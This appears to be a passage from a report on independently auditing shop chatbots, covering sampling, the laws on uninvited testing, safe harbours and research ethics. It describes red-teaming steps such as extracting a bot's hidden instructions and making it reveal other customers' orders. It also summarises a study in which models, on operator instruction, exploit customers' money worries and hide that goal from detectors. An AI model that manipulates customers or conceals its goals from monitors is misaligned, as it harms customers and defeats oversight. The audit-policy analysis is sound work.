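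Testing the 500 registered bots more thoroughly does not help either. A random sample of 100 of the 10,000 shops would usually give an estimate between about 11% and 27%, which is imprecise but much closer to the true rate than 2%. A tester who has only the register, and assumes nothing about the other 9,500 bots, can conclude only that the overall rate is between 0.1% and 95.1%.

The bias could also go the other way, because operators who already suspect a problem may be the most eager to get help. Registration can also lead operators to change their bots. If the 500 shops corrected obvious mistakes before enrolling, registration did some good, but the 2% figure describes bots that their operators had prepared for a test.

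### Operators with something to hide

Operators whose bots have deliberate faults have an obvious reason not to register them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied bots whose operators direct them against customers. In one example, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to accept a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. With no hidden goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When the operator instructed it to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's shortage of money as a reason to take the voucher.

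The researchers wrote 540 everyday scenarios, each with two options, and tested 15 models. They first asked each model for its recommendation 20 times without a hidden goal, and kept only the scenarios in which it clearly preferred one option. They then made the other option the operator's goal. Customers' messages came in pairs that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". Comparing the replies to each pair let the researchers separate ordinary sales talk from attempts to exploit a weakness.

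Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the operator's goal, and 12 exploited customers' distress or money worries to do so. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies. Among the nine open-weight models, the share of replies that pushed the goal's option rose from 13.9% without the goal to 54.1% with it. The goal also increased exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more when customers said money was tight than when they said it wasn't.

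The study used invented companies and single replies, so it doesn't show how many real operators give such instructions. But doing so would take little effort, since one sentence was enough for most of the models. An operator that has written that sentence would find it easier not to register than to show it to a tester who asks for the bot's instructions, or to remove it during the test.

Jiang and colleagues also tried to detect the manipulation from conversations alone. Their best detector was 83% accurate at deciding whether a push exploited the customer's situation, compared with 50% for guessing. Telling whether the operator was responsible was much harder, because models sometimes push an option without being instructed to. When the model had instructions to hide its goal, detectors trained on openly pursued goals did little better than chance. Two people who tried the same task on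 50 replies got 56% and 66% right.

The researchers suggest that platforms could require operators to register their bots' commercial goals, so an investigator could look them up. This would help with operators that are open about selling a particular product. An operator willing to mislead its customers would probably register false goals too, so the platform would have to compare the entry with the bot's actual instructions. If registration were voluntary, operators that didn't register would have no entry to check.

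### Discovering bots, then inviting their operators

A tester can combine self-registration with automated discovery by first listing bots from stored web pages, without contacting anyone. The tester then chooses some of the bots at random, notifies their operators and invites them to register, and sends test messages only to the bots whose operators accept. This respects the operators' wishes and, unlike an open register, shows how many declined.

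The list also helps the tester correct for some differences between operators that accept and those that don't. Suppose the tester invites 1,000 shops and 200 accept. Nine of their bots fail (4.5%). The stored pages show that 20 of the 200 shops use an outdated version of the plugin, as do 320 of the 800 that didn't accept. Five of the 20 outdated bots fail (25%), compared with four of the 180 up-to-date ones (2.2%).

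Across all 1,000 shops, 34% use the outdated version. Weighting the two failure rates by these shares gives 0.34 × 25% + 0.66 × 2.2%, or about 10%, more than double the uncorrected figure. This estimate is reliable only if shops with the same plugin version are otherwise alike, whether or not they accepted. It also depends heavily on only 20 bots. Stored pages don't show which operators have told their bots to exploit customers, so the correction can't account for them.

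Getting operators to reply may be the hardest part. A shop owner who gets an unexpected email asking them to change their domain settings has good reason to suspect fraud. The tester should have a public page that explains the project and a phone number that the owner can check independently. An invitation through the plugin's settings page might work better, though the vendor could choose to invite only its best customers. To prevent this, the tester should give the vendor a random list of owners to invite and ask how many of them received the message.

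Silence doesn't count as acceptance, because many owners will never see the invitation. Repeated reminders would soon become a nuisance.

Notification can still help operators who don't agree to testing. If a stored page shows that a shop uses a plugin version with a known flaw, the tester can tell the owner without sending the bot any messages. The owner can then update the plugin.

The mixed design seems the best starting point for a survey of accidental faults, such as wrong deadlines or leaked orders. It costs more than a simple crawl and will usually cover fewer bots, but the operators that take part can provide deeper access and are likely to act on the results. It is a poor way to catch deliberate manipulation because the operators responsible can ignore the invitation.

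To investigate those operators, a tester could ask customers to share conversations they have already had. Jiang and colleagues mention transcripts from consumer complaints and a browser extension that customers install themselves. This method sends the operator no test messages, but the transcripts may contain sensitive details, and people who complain aren't typical customers. A tester who needs a controlled experiment must get help from an authority with legal powers or test the bot without the operator's permission.

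## What contracts and computer law allow without the operator's permission

An operator that never agreed to a test can claim that the tester broke a contract, usually a website's terms of service, or accessed a computer without authorisation, which is a crime in many countries. A contract claim is usually easier to prove, but losing one is much less serious for the tester. Computer-access law worries testers more because legislators wrote it for break-ins, and it is often unclear how it applies to a chatbot that strangers can persuade to give things away.

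### What terms of service forbid

A tester who types into the shop's chat window may be subject to the terms of the shop, the plugin vendor and the model developer. Such terms often forbid visitors to send automated questions, open accounts under false names, or get around filters and message limits. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, for example, banned users from automatically extracting the model's output or trying to bypass its safety measures. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 banned jailbreaking without the company's prior authorisation.

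These bans apply to honest research as well as abuse. Jarin and colleagues needed invented people and an automated browser to find out what chatbots remember. Red teams have to try to get around a safeguard to learn whether it works.

Terms bind only people who have agreed to them. American courts generally ask whether a visitor had reasonable notice of the terms and did something that showed agreement. Ticking a box to open an account is usually enough, but a link at the bottom of the page often isn't. In 2014, a federal appeals court refused to hold a Barnes & Noble customer to terms linked that way. A shop would therefore find it easier to enforce its terms against a tester with a customer account than against a stranger who opened the chat window and asked about returns.

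A contract's wording also affects what it prohibits. In January 2024, a California judge ruled that Meta's terms did not prohibit the data company Bright Data from collecting public Facebook and Instagram pages while logged out.

### What a company can do about a breach

An operator's easiest response to unauthorized testing is to close the tester's account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied other people's work. The company gave no warning or refunds, and it made new accounts difficult to open by also banning credit cards and email addresses. A suspension can also hurt a researcher's other work if it depends on the same account.

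A company can also block a kind of software. In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, a Meta assistant that shops for its users, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a popup told customers that continued access by an unauthorised agent would break the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon objected in particular that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing. Amazon would probably also block a similar agent if an auditor used it to question Amazon's own chatbot.

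Suing takes more effort, partly because the company normally has to prove a loss, and a few hundred test questions cost it very little. Some companies set the damages in advance in their terms. In November 2024 X, formerly Twitter, added a term that sets damages at $15,000 for every million posts someone collects in a day.

X also brought the best-known contract suit against researchers. It sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had collected posts to study hate speech on the platform, and blamed the group for tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X was trying to punish the group for what it had published. X appealed. The decision is encouraging for auditors who publish, but a small research group would have struggled to pay for the defence.

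### What AI developers have promised researchers

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers in early 2024: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Several ran bug bounties with some legal protection, but these covered traditional security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account. They generally didn't cover jailbreaks or prompts that make a model produce hate speech. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney seemed to have a way to appeal a suspension.

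OpenAI extended its protection to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper, though the scope remained ambiguous. A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

It is hard to say how much research these policies have prevented. Longpre and colleagues relied partly on conversations with people in the field, which they acknowledge left out anyone the legal risk had deterred altogether.

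Developers have since paid for some of the research that their terms forbid. In August 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that could get GPT-5 to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. Researchers had to apply and, if accepted, sign a confidentiality agreement. A bounty like this gives the company useful information about its safeguards, but the public may never hear what the researchers found.

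Researcher-access programmes, which typically offer free use of a model through its API, have a similar weakness: the company decides who gets in. Longpre and colleagues report that applicants often got no reply, and that researchers believed personal contacts at OpenAI improved their chances. Free credits also don't necessarily exempt researchers from the usage policy.

HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other organisations, offers a standard text that any of them can adopt, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. It builds on a 2022 version for ordinary security research (Help Net Security, *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*) and also covers research on AI safety and unintended behaviour (CyberScoop). An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith research as authorised, not to sue, and to waive terms that would forbid the work. The agreement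 binds only organisations that have adopted the text and covers only AI systems they own or control.

### Legal and technical safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues want developers to make two promises. With a *legal* safe harbour, a company agrees not to sue people who do good-faith research within published rules. With a *technical* safe harbour, it agrees not to suspend their accounts, or to restore them if it suspends them by mistake. Researchers need both because the legal promise doesn't stop an automatic filter from closing their account, which could lose them a year's work, and the technical promise doesn't prevent a lawsuit.

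In return, researchers would have to stay within scope, report flaws promptly, avoid disrupting the service and leave other people's data alone. If they came across personal data anyway, they would have to stop testing, report it and delete their copies.

Longpre and colleagues argue that this wouldn't protect criminals, because a researcher would have to show afterwards that they had followed the rules. That is convincing for the legal promise, but the technical one is harder to keep because a filter has to block or allow someone before anybody has looked at their motives. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or non-profits approve researchers and issue access keys that the developer can trace, or setting up an independent appeals process. Approval in advance would suit a long university project much better than a journalist with a week to check a tip.

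Neither promise binds anyone else. If the plugin vendor promises not to sue, the shop and the model developer can still sue. GitHub's bounty rules say that before it passes the substance of a report to another affected company, it tells the researcher and gets that company's commitment not to take legal action. It shares the researcher's name only with written permission.

The bounty that Kaya and colleagues relied on could protect them from the vendor if they followed the bounty's rules, but the owners of the 300 websites hadn't promised them anything.

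A company's promise can't bind a prosecutor either, but it may still help. Most computer-access offences depend on the access being unauthorised, which would be difficult to prove if the system's owner had publicly invited the testing. The invitation has no effect on other offences, and Longpre and colleagues point out that generating certain images is illegal in some countries even for a red team.

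In its definition of good faith, the US Department of Justice asks researchers to avoid harm to individuals and the public. IBM (2025) uses nearly the same words in its safe harbour policy but adds harm to IBM. This probably means damage to its systems, but a nervous researcher might worry that it also covers damage to its reputation.

### When access becomes hacking in American law

The main federal statute on hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), first passed in 1984. It makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. A company can also sue under the Act, but must show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

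The shop might have trouble reaching that sum. If it pays one cent for each reply, 3,000 test messages cost $30. The rest would have to come from work such as investigating the messages, which would take about 50 hours at $100 an hour. Prosecutors don't need to show any loss to bring the basic charge.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant took money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access because he was entitled to enter that part of the computer, even though his reason was improper. It compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down. This approach later shaped disputes over collecting data from websites, as Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* explains. The Court left open whether only technical barriers can close the gate or whether a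 contract can too.

In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district judge in Washington ruled that breaking a public website's terms isn't a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, since otherwise website owners could decide what counts as a crime. Christian Sandvig, whose research programme for auditing platforms appeared in 2014, and other researchers had challenged the Act because they feared prosecution for audits that broke websites' terms. Two of them planned to create fictitious employers and job seekers on hiring sites to test for discrimination. Given his ruling, the researchers no longer had anything to fear from the Act, and he dismissed the case. A district judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

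A tester can comply with hacking law and still owe money for breaking a contract. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the data company hiQ had collected public LinkedIn profiles and continued after LinkedIn told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, thought that the ban on access "without authorization" probably doesn't apply to a public website, because anyone can view it without permission. But this ruling was preliminary, and a judge later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly through contractors who used fake accounts. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

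The same court had been stricter about access through accounts. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), users had willingly given a company their login details. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the court held that the platform could still revoke the company's access, and that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter was unauthorised. Ignoring such a letter from the shop is therefore much riskier for a tester who has been working behind a login.

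### The Justice Department's policy on research

In May 2022 the Department of Justice directed prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. Prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the person was doing such research and intended to, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022). The department also decided not to prosecute most people who merely exceed what a contract allows, as Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022) explains. One example it gave was creating fictional accounts on hiring and housing websites, which covers the plan in *Sandvig v. Barr*.

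This makes a federal prosecution of a careful auditor unlikely, but it is only a policy, which the department can withdraw without asking Congress. A defendant can't rely on it in court, and it doesn't stop a company from suing, as Krebs on Security's *What Counts as “Good Faith Security Research?”* (2022) points out. State prosecutors, who enforce their own computer-crime laws, don't have to follow it.

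The policy also concerns security flaws. A chatbot that reveals a stranger's order clearly has one, but it is much less clear that giving worse answers to speakers of African American English counts as one. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) complained in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that protections for security research hadn't reached AI safety research. A test of dialects needs the protection less, though, because it would usually involve only ordinary questions.

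### Amazon and Perplexity

The leading case on AI agents began in November 2025, when Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. Amazon had told Perplexity to stay off its site. In March 2026, a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban pending trial.

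The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, wrote that the user accessed Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. On the evidence then before the court, Perplexity's own servers never communicated with Amazon's. He also relied on the rule that courts resolve ambiguity in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, and worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers criminals.

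Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider (Konnath, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint, relying more heavily on contract law and accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by Perplexity's own servers.

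At a November hearing, the district judge indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December she narrowed the lawsuit but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Smith had expressly allowed that different facts could lead to a different result.

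The August ruling doesn't give AI agents a right to use websites, and Smith noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms. It also doesn't help somebody who sends test messages from their own computer, because that person is the user and plainly does the accessing. The ruling is more useful to a research group that gives volunteers a browser extension for recording their own conversations with chatbots. Smith discussed an earlier case in which a district judge had declined to treat an extension that passively collected Facebook data from users' browsers as accessing Facebook's servers.

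### Copyright law and digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted work. It can apply to testers who break no hacking law. In 2007 a California court found that Ticketmaster was likely to win a claim that software that bypassed its CAPTCHAs violated this section. Yan and colleagues used a program to get past CAPTCHAs on the GPT Store, whereas the testers in *FORGETMENOT* had a person solve them, which is legally much safer.

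Every three years the US Copyright Office considers exemptions from Section 1201. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for one that would let them investigate bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Register of Copyrights, who runs the office, recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress refused it. The Register objected mainly because the obstacles the researchers described, such as account suspensions, came from companies' control over their own services, so an exemption wouldn't have removed them.

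The refusal leaves researchers without the certainty they wanted, but its reasoning suggests that much chatbot testing doesn't involve Section 1201 at all. The general exemption for security research remained in place after the same round. It covers software on a device the researcher has lawfully acquired, or on someone else's computer with the owner's authorisation. Kaya and colleagues' private installations fit the first description, while the shop's live server fits the second only if the shop agrees.

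Courts have taken circumvention seriously in recent cases against companies that collect data in bulk. In October 2026 a California judge allowed a suit to continue that accuses ByteDance, TikTok's owner, of bypassing YouTube's protections to gather training videos, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. An auditor who defeats a technical barrier to collect a few hundred pages has a more sympathetic purpose, but the section contains no general exception for good causes.

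### Britain and Portugal

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is simpler and in some ways harsher. A person commits an offence by making a computer do something in order to access a program or data, knowing the access is unauthorised. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the person caused damage or broke through a barrier. The maximum sentence for the basic offence is two years in prison, and the Act gives researchers no public-interest defence.

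Security companies have campaigned for such a defence for years. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering one for people who find and report vulnerabilities within set safeguards. Until Parliament passes one, a British tester depends on having consent or on not knowing that it was missing.

Portugal went further in the same month by writing an exemption into its cybercrime law. Researchers who enter a system without permission escape punishment if their only aim is to find vulnerabilities they didn't create and improve security by reporting them. They may not earn anything beyond their normal pay. They must report what they find immediately to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre, do no more than is necessary, and delete any data within ten days of the repair. The law rules out malware, password theft, phishing, social engineering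 and attempts to overload a service.

It isn't obvious how the Portuguese law applies to chatbots. "Social engineering" normally means deceiving people, but a message forged to look as if it came from the shop's owner is a similar trick on a machine. A bot that gives the wrong deadline for returns may not have a vulnerability in the law's sense.

| | United States | United Kingdom | Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|
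| What makes access unlawful | Entering a computer, or a part of it, that is off limits | Getting at programs or data while knowing that one lacks consent | Entering a system without permission from its owner or the law |
| Protection for researchers | A federal charging policy, which is no defence in court | No special defence in the Act | An exemption from punishment, with strict conditions |
| Whether the company can sue under the same law | Yes, with a loss of at least $5,000 | No, but it can sue for breach of contract | The exemption concerns punishment, so other claims remain possible |

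More than one of these laws can apply to the same test. A tester in Lisbon might question a British shop's bot that runs on an American company's servers. The Portuguese exemption would be little help if British police investigated. It isn't realistic to check the law for every site in a survey as large as the one by Kaya and colleagues. A tester can check the law in the countries where they work and where most of the bots are, and for the rest use only methods that are lawful nearly everywhere.

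### Reading the shop's page

A tester who opens a shop's home page and checks its code for the marker of a chatbot plugin runs very little risk under computer law. The shop published the page for anyone to read, and a browser has to download the code to display it. Reading an archived copy is even less risky.

People have still faced threats of prosecution for doing less than testing a bot. In 2021 a journalist in Missouri noticed that the code of a state website contained teachers' Social Security numbers. He warned the state and delayed his story until it had removed them. The governor called him a hacker and asked for him to be prosecuted, but the county prosecutor declined to bring charges.

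Bulk copying remains in dispute, especially after an owner has objected. The reasoning in *hiQ* favours the tester under hacking law, though other American appeals courts needn't follow it. Copyright and contract rules vary more between countries. In the EU, research organisations may copy material for computer analysis in scientific research if they have lawful access to it, and a website's terms can't override that right. Journalists and commercial auditors have a weaker right, which a website can opt out of.

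### Asking an ordinary question

If the tester then asks the bot how long customers have to return a kettle, the shop has little basis for calling the question an intrusion, because it put the chat window there for such questions and the bot answers from information meant for customers. In the United States, the tester's motive shouldn't matter after *Van Buren*. In Britain, a shop that invites questions from the public has in effect consented to them.

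A program that sends 3,000 questions is harder to defend. If the tester agreed to terms that forbid automation, running it is a breach of contract in most countries. In America it could also count as hacking, depending on how courts resolve the question the Supreme Court left open in *Van Buren*, though *Sandvig* and *hiQ* suggest that it doesn't. The tester's legal position is weaker if the shop withdraws its permission in writing. A chat window on a public page resembles the profiles in *hiQ*, while one that appears only after customers log in is closer to *Power Ventures*. A cautious tester would stop in either case and get legal advice.

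Sending too many messages can be a separate offence. Both American and British law punish people who intentionally disrupt a computer, and British law also covers reckless disruption. A tester who keeps sending messages after noticing that the shop's website has slowed down would struggle to argue that the disruption was an accident.

### Trying to extract the hidden instructions

The law is least certain at the third step, when the tester tries to make the bot reveal the instructions the shop wrote for it. If the tester has accepted terms that forbid this, the attempt breaches the contract and the company can close the account. An American court could rule either way on whether the attempt counts as hacking.

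The tester would argue that access was open, because they typed ordinary text into a public chat window and the bot sent its instructions in reply. The operator would answer that the instructions were off limits, like a locked folder on a computer the public can otherwise use, and that the tester obtained them by defeating a protection. OpenAI used similar language when *The New York Times* sued it for copyright infringement, arguing that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking, as Longpre and colleagues note.

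Whether a test is allowed without the operator's permission may depend on the method. Asking a bot for its instructions looks like conversation. Exploiting the forged-history fault, as Kaya and colleagues did, looks much more like conventional hacking, because the tester alters data that the plugin is supposed to control. A tester would find it hard to convince a British court that they believed the shop had agreed to it.

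British law may be more favourable to a tester who has a bounty. Under the Computer Misuse Act, access is authorised if *any* person entitled to control it has consented. If the instructions the shop wrote are stored on the vendor's servers, the vendor's bounty might therefore be enough. The shop could reply that its contract with the vendor doesn't allow the vendor to give outsiders access.

A company might also claim that its chatbot's instructions are a trade secret. OpenEvidence, which makes a medical chatbot, sued its rival Pathway Medical in February 2025, alleging that Pathway had used hostile prompts to extract the chatbot's instructions. OpenEvidence also accused Pathway of using a medical professional's identifier to gain access, so the case is a poor guide to testing chatbots that anyone can use. An auditor has a better defense against such a claim than a competitor does, but should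 think carefully before publishing the instructions word for word.

### Reaching another customer's data

At the last step, the tester tries to make the bot reveal somebody else's order. A tester who gets past a login to reach a real customer's account has probably committed a crime in all three countries, unless the Portuguese exemption applies. A prosecutor may decide not to charge a tester who meant well, but good intentions don't amount to authorisation.

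The harder case is a bot that shows an order's details to anyone who enters the order number. In 2010 Andrew Auernheimer and another man found that an AT&T server would return a customer's email address to anyone who supplied the right iPad identifier. They used a program to guess identifiers and collected about 114,000 addresses. A jury convicted Auernheimer under the CFAA and he received 41 months in prison. An appeals court threw out the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state, so it did not settle whether taking data from a server that requires no password counts as unauthorized access. *Van Buren* and *hiQ* help the defence in such a case, but it is unclear how much, so an auditor who tests a bot this way still takes a legal risk.

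Germany's main hacking offence explicitly requires the offender to overcome a protection against access, so guessing order numbers on an unprotected bot may fall outside it. In Britain the same guesses could be an offence, because the prosecution need only prove that the tester knew the access was unauthorised.

The two-account test, in which both accounts belong to the tester, avoids much of the risk. It doesn't seek a stranger's information, and a prosecutor would struggle to call it harmful. The shop could still object that the tester broke its terms by inventing a customer, or had no authority to probe its access controls. If a real customer's order appears by accident, the tester didn't intend to obtain it. Sending the same prompt again to see whose order comes next would be harder to call unintentional, because by then the tester knows what the bot will do.

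### Personal data in the replies

A tester who saves a reply with a customer's name and address also takes on duties under data-protection law. In the EU and the UK, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a research group or company that stores this data, even if it did not want it. The group or company needs a legal basis, which for an independent auditor will usually be a legitimate interest that outweighs the harm to the customer. It must delete any data it does not need and protect the rest. Health details and some other sensitive information require a stronger justification.

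The GDPR also generally requires an organisation to tell people when it has obtained their data from another source. Researchers can be exempt if this would take disproportionate effort, for instance when a survey of thousands of bots has picked up scattered names. A tester who has one customer's email address and could write to them has a weaker claim to the exemption. For most audits, the best evidence is a redacted copy that shows the bot revealed an address but hides the address itself.

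In Britain, it is also a crime to knowingly or recklessly obtain personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for it. Journalists and academics have a defence if they intended to publish and reasonably believed that obtaining the data was in the public interest. The Computer Misuse Act has no such defence, so a researcher charged under both laws for the same message might have a defence only to the data-protection charge.

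The shop has duties too. If its bot has shown a customer's order to a stranger, that may be a personal data breach, and under the GDPR the shop must tell its regulator within 72 hours of learning about it unless harm to the customer is unlikely. The customer may be at little risk if the stranger was a researcher who deleted the reply at once. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* acknowledges that some privacy laws leave it unclear what counts as a reportable breach, and suggests that a clear statement authorising research may help distinguish a tester's discovery from a reportable breach. The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, and its states have their own rules on breaches, so the shop's duties there can depend on where the customer lives.

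Testers need to take the same care with their own prompts. A tester who types in a real customer's name and illness to see whether the bot will discuss that customer has sent the information to the shop, and probably to the plugin vendor and the model developer too.

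## Ethical limits on uninvited testing, and how flaws are reported

Sending the shop's bot 3,000 ordinary questions may be legal, but the shop still pays for the replies. An owner who hasn't heard about a test can't object to it or ask the tester to wait until after Christmas. The tester has to weigh the owner's interests against the value of the findings, and has an obvious motive to favour the findings.

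### Reasons to test without asking

When a bot fails, the customer often suffers more than the operator. Suppose the shop's bot tells a customer that she has 30 days to return a kettle, when sale items have only 14. If she sends it back on day 20, she loses the price of the kettle and the shop keeps the money. If testers always needed permission, the shop could decide whether its customers ever learned of the mistake. Restaurant critics don't ask restaurants for permission to eat there, and a tester who asks about returns is doing much the same thing. (Critics do pay for their meals, though.)

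This argument justifies asking what a customer might ask, but not forging messages from the shop's owner to learn about a kettle. A tester could reasonably go further with a bot that advised people on drug doses, because it could do far more damage.

Asking permission also lets an operator refuse, and operators with the most to hide have the most reason to do so. But an honest operator may refuse because she is busy or worried about what the tests will cost her, so a refusal is weak evidence of wrongdoing. Testing after a refusal is harder to defend than testing without asking, which may tempt testers not to ask. Testers should decide whether they would accept a refusal before they contact any operator.

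A warning can also change what the tester sees. The housing audits of the 1970s would have failed if landlords had known which applicants were testers. If the shop owner corrects the returns page before the test, customers get the right deadline, and the tester loses only an example of a common mistake. But if she has told the bot to mislead customers, she can delete the instruction for a week and then put it back. Testing without warning is therefore much easier to justify for deliberate manipulation than for accidents.

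### What the shop and its customers can lose

The cost of a test depends on how the shop pays for its bot. Suppose each message makes the model read 4,000 tokens, mostly the bot's instructions and passages from the website, and write 200. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, a reply costs one cent, so 3,000 messages cost $30. If the bot also passes 2% of the messages to an employee who spends five minutes on each at $24 an hour, those 60 messages cost $120 in staff time, four times the cost of all the replies.

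A shop on a fixed monthly plan could lose more. Suppose its plan covers 2,000 replies, of which customers normally use 1,400. A tester who starts on the first of the month and sends 150 messages every three hours will use up the plan in less than two days. The bot then leaves about 1,300 customer messages unanswered. If one in 50 would have led to a sale with a profit of $15, the shop loses $390 in profit and nearly $80 in staff time. The tester sees only that the bot has stopped replying.

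Sending 20 questions to each of 150 shops takes the same 3,000 messages but costs each pay-as-you-go shop only about a dollar on average. However, even if a shop's bot answers all 20 correctly, the upper bound on its error rate is still about 14%. The tester could describe the shops as a group but couldn't say that any one shop's bot is reliable.

Pretending to be a customer deceives nobody as long as only a bot is answering. If an employee takes over the chat, the tester is wasting that person's time on a made-up enquiry, and should explain and apologise at once. Placing fake orders on a live site is worse because somebody may pack them. A bot with tools could also issue a refund or book a courier before any employee notices.

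Other customers have the least say in whether a test happens. If a customer's address appears in the tester's chat window, the test has caused the kind of leak it was meant to prevent. One accidental exposure is enough to report. The tester should leave it to the shop to check its own records and find out how many orders the bot would reveal.

Publishing the results can also do harm, and how much depends on the finding. An attacker gains nothing from learning that a bot gets the returns deadline wrong, but could target thousands of websites with a message that makes every bot on a popular plugin reveal customers' orders.

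Asking the shop's bot a few ordinary questions without permission seems acceptable, but attacking the live bot generally doesn't, because the tester can usually attack a private installation of the plugin instead. The decision is harder when the tester suspects a serious fault that appears only on the live site and that the operator would probably hide. The tester could report the suspicion to a regulator or ask customers to share past conversations with the bot. A tester who attacks the live bot anyway should be able to explain why neither option would have worked.

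### The Menlo Report's four principles

Computer researchers faced similar questions long before chatbots. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, adapts the ethics of medical and behavioural research to computer and network research. It takes three principles from the Belmont Report of 1979. Respect for persons means that people take part voluntarily and that researchers also consider bystanders. Beneficence means keeping harm low and benefits high, and justice means sharing burdens and benefits fairly. *The Menlo Report* adds a fourth principle, respect for law and the public interest, which includes being open about methods and accountable for results.

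American research rules mainly protect the people a researcher studies. A chatbot isn't a person, so a university's ethics board might conclude that it has nothing to review. *The Menlo Report* instead recommends asking whether the research could harm anyone, including people it doesn't study. If a shop runs the chatbot, its owner, staff and customers would all count.

An ethics board can waive informed consent if a study meets four conditions:

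- It poses no more than minimal risk to the people involved.
- The waiver won't harm their rights or welfare.
- The researchers couldn't practicably do the study without it.
- The researchers give people further information afterwards, where appropriate.

Twenty questions about returns would probably meet the first two conditions. The third is easier to meet for a large survey than for one shop, because writing to 10,000 owners in dozens of languages is a huge job, while writing to one takes five minutes. A tester interested in one shop therefore needs a better reason for not asking permission, such as evidence that the owner would hide the fault. To meet the fourth condition, the tester could email the owner afterwards to explain the test, give the results and offer to delete the replies.

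*The Menlo Report* also allows a network or platform owner to consent for its customers when asking each one is impractical. This gives some support to Kaya and colleagues, who relied on a plugin vendor's bug bounty. But the report says consent for one research purpose doesn't cover another, and Kaya and colleagues were also collecting the owners' instructions.

Under the principle of justice, researchers shouldn't choose a group to study merely because it is convenient. A tester who studies only small shops with WordPress plugins, because their bots are easy to find, puts the burden of the research on the businesses least able to bear it. A fairer survey would include some larger companies, even if their bots took longer to find.

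These principles don't settle every case, and they assume an ethics board will apply them. Many journalists and commercial testers don't have one, but they could still ask someone outside the project to read the plan before they send anything.

### Customs from internet scanning

Researchers who scan the internet can't ask the owners of millions of addresses for permission before sending each one a short probe, so they have developed customs instead. When Ullrich wrote *Researchers Scanning the Internet* (2025), he was tracking 36 groups that do this, which used about 33,000 addresses. He noted that there is no clear definition of when a scan is inappropriate. Some people object to any scan without permission, while others accept scans that cause no damage and don't exploit flaws.

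People who scan networks should at least identify themselves. Ullrich recommends RFC 9511, which describes how to do this, such as by putting a file on the sending computer that explains the probes and gives a contact. ZMap, a widely used scanning tool, comes with advice to scan as slowly as the research allows, to scan even more slowly when the target group is small, and to let network operators opt out. Careful researchers also record only what they need and stop if a probe causes trouble.

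| Custom | In an internet scan | With the shop's bot |
|---|---|---|
| Identify yourself | A page at the sending address explains the study | The owner may never see the sending address, and a notice in the message could change the reply, so the tester should also write to the owner |
| Limit the load | Send probes slowly | Limit the total number of messages as well as the speed |
| Offer an opt-out | Leave out any network whose operator asks | Tell the owner early enough to refuse, or explain afterwards why that was impossible |
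| Collect little | Record whether and how an address responded | Keep the deadline the bot gave and delete any names |
| Stop when harm appears | Stop probing a device that crashes | Stop if an employee joins, a tool acts, a stranger's data appears or the bot goes silent |

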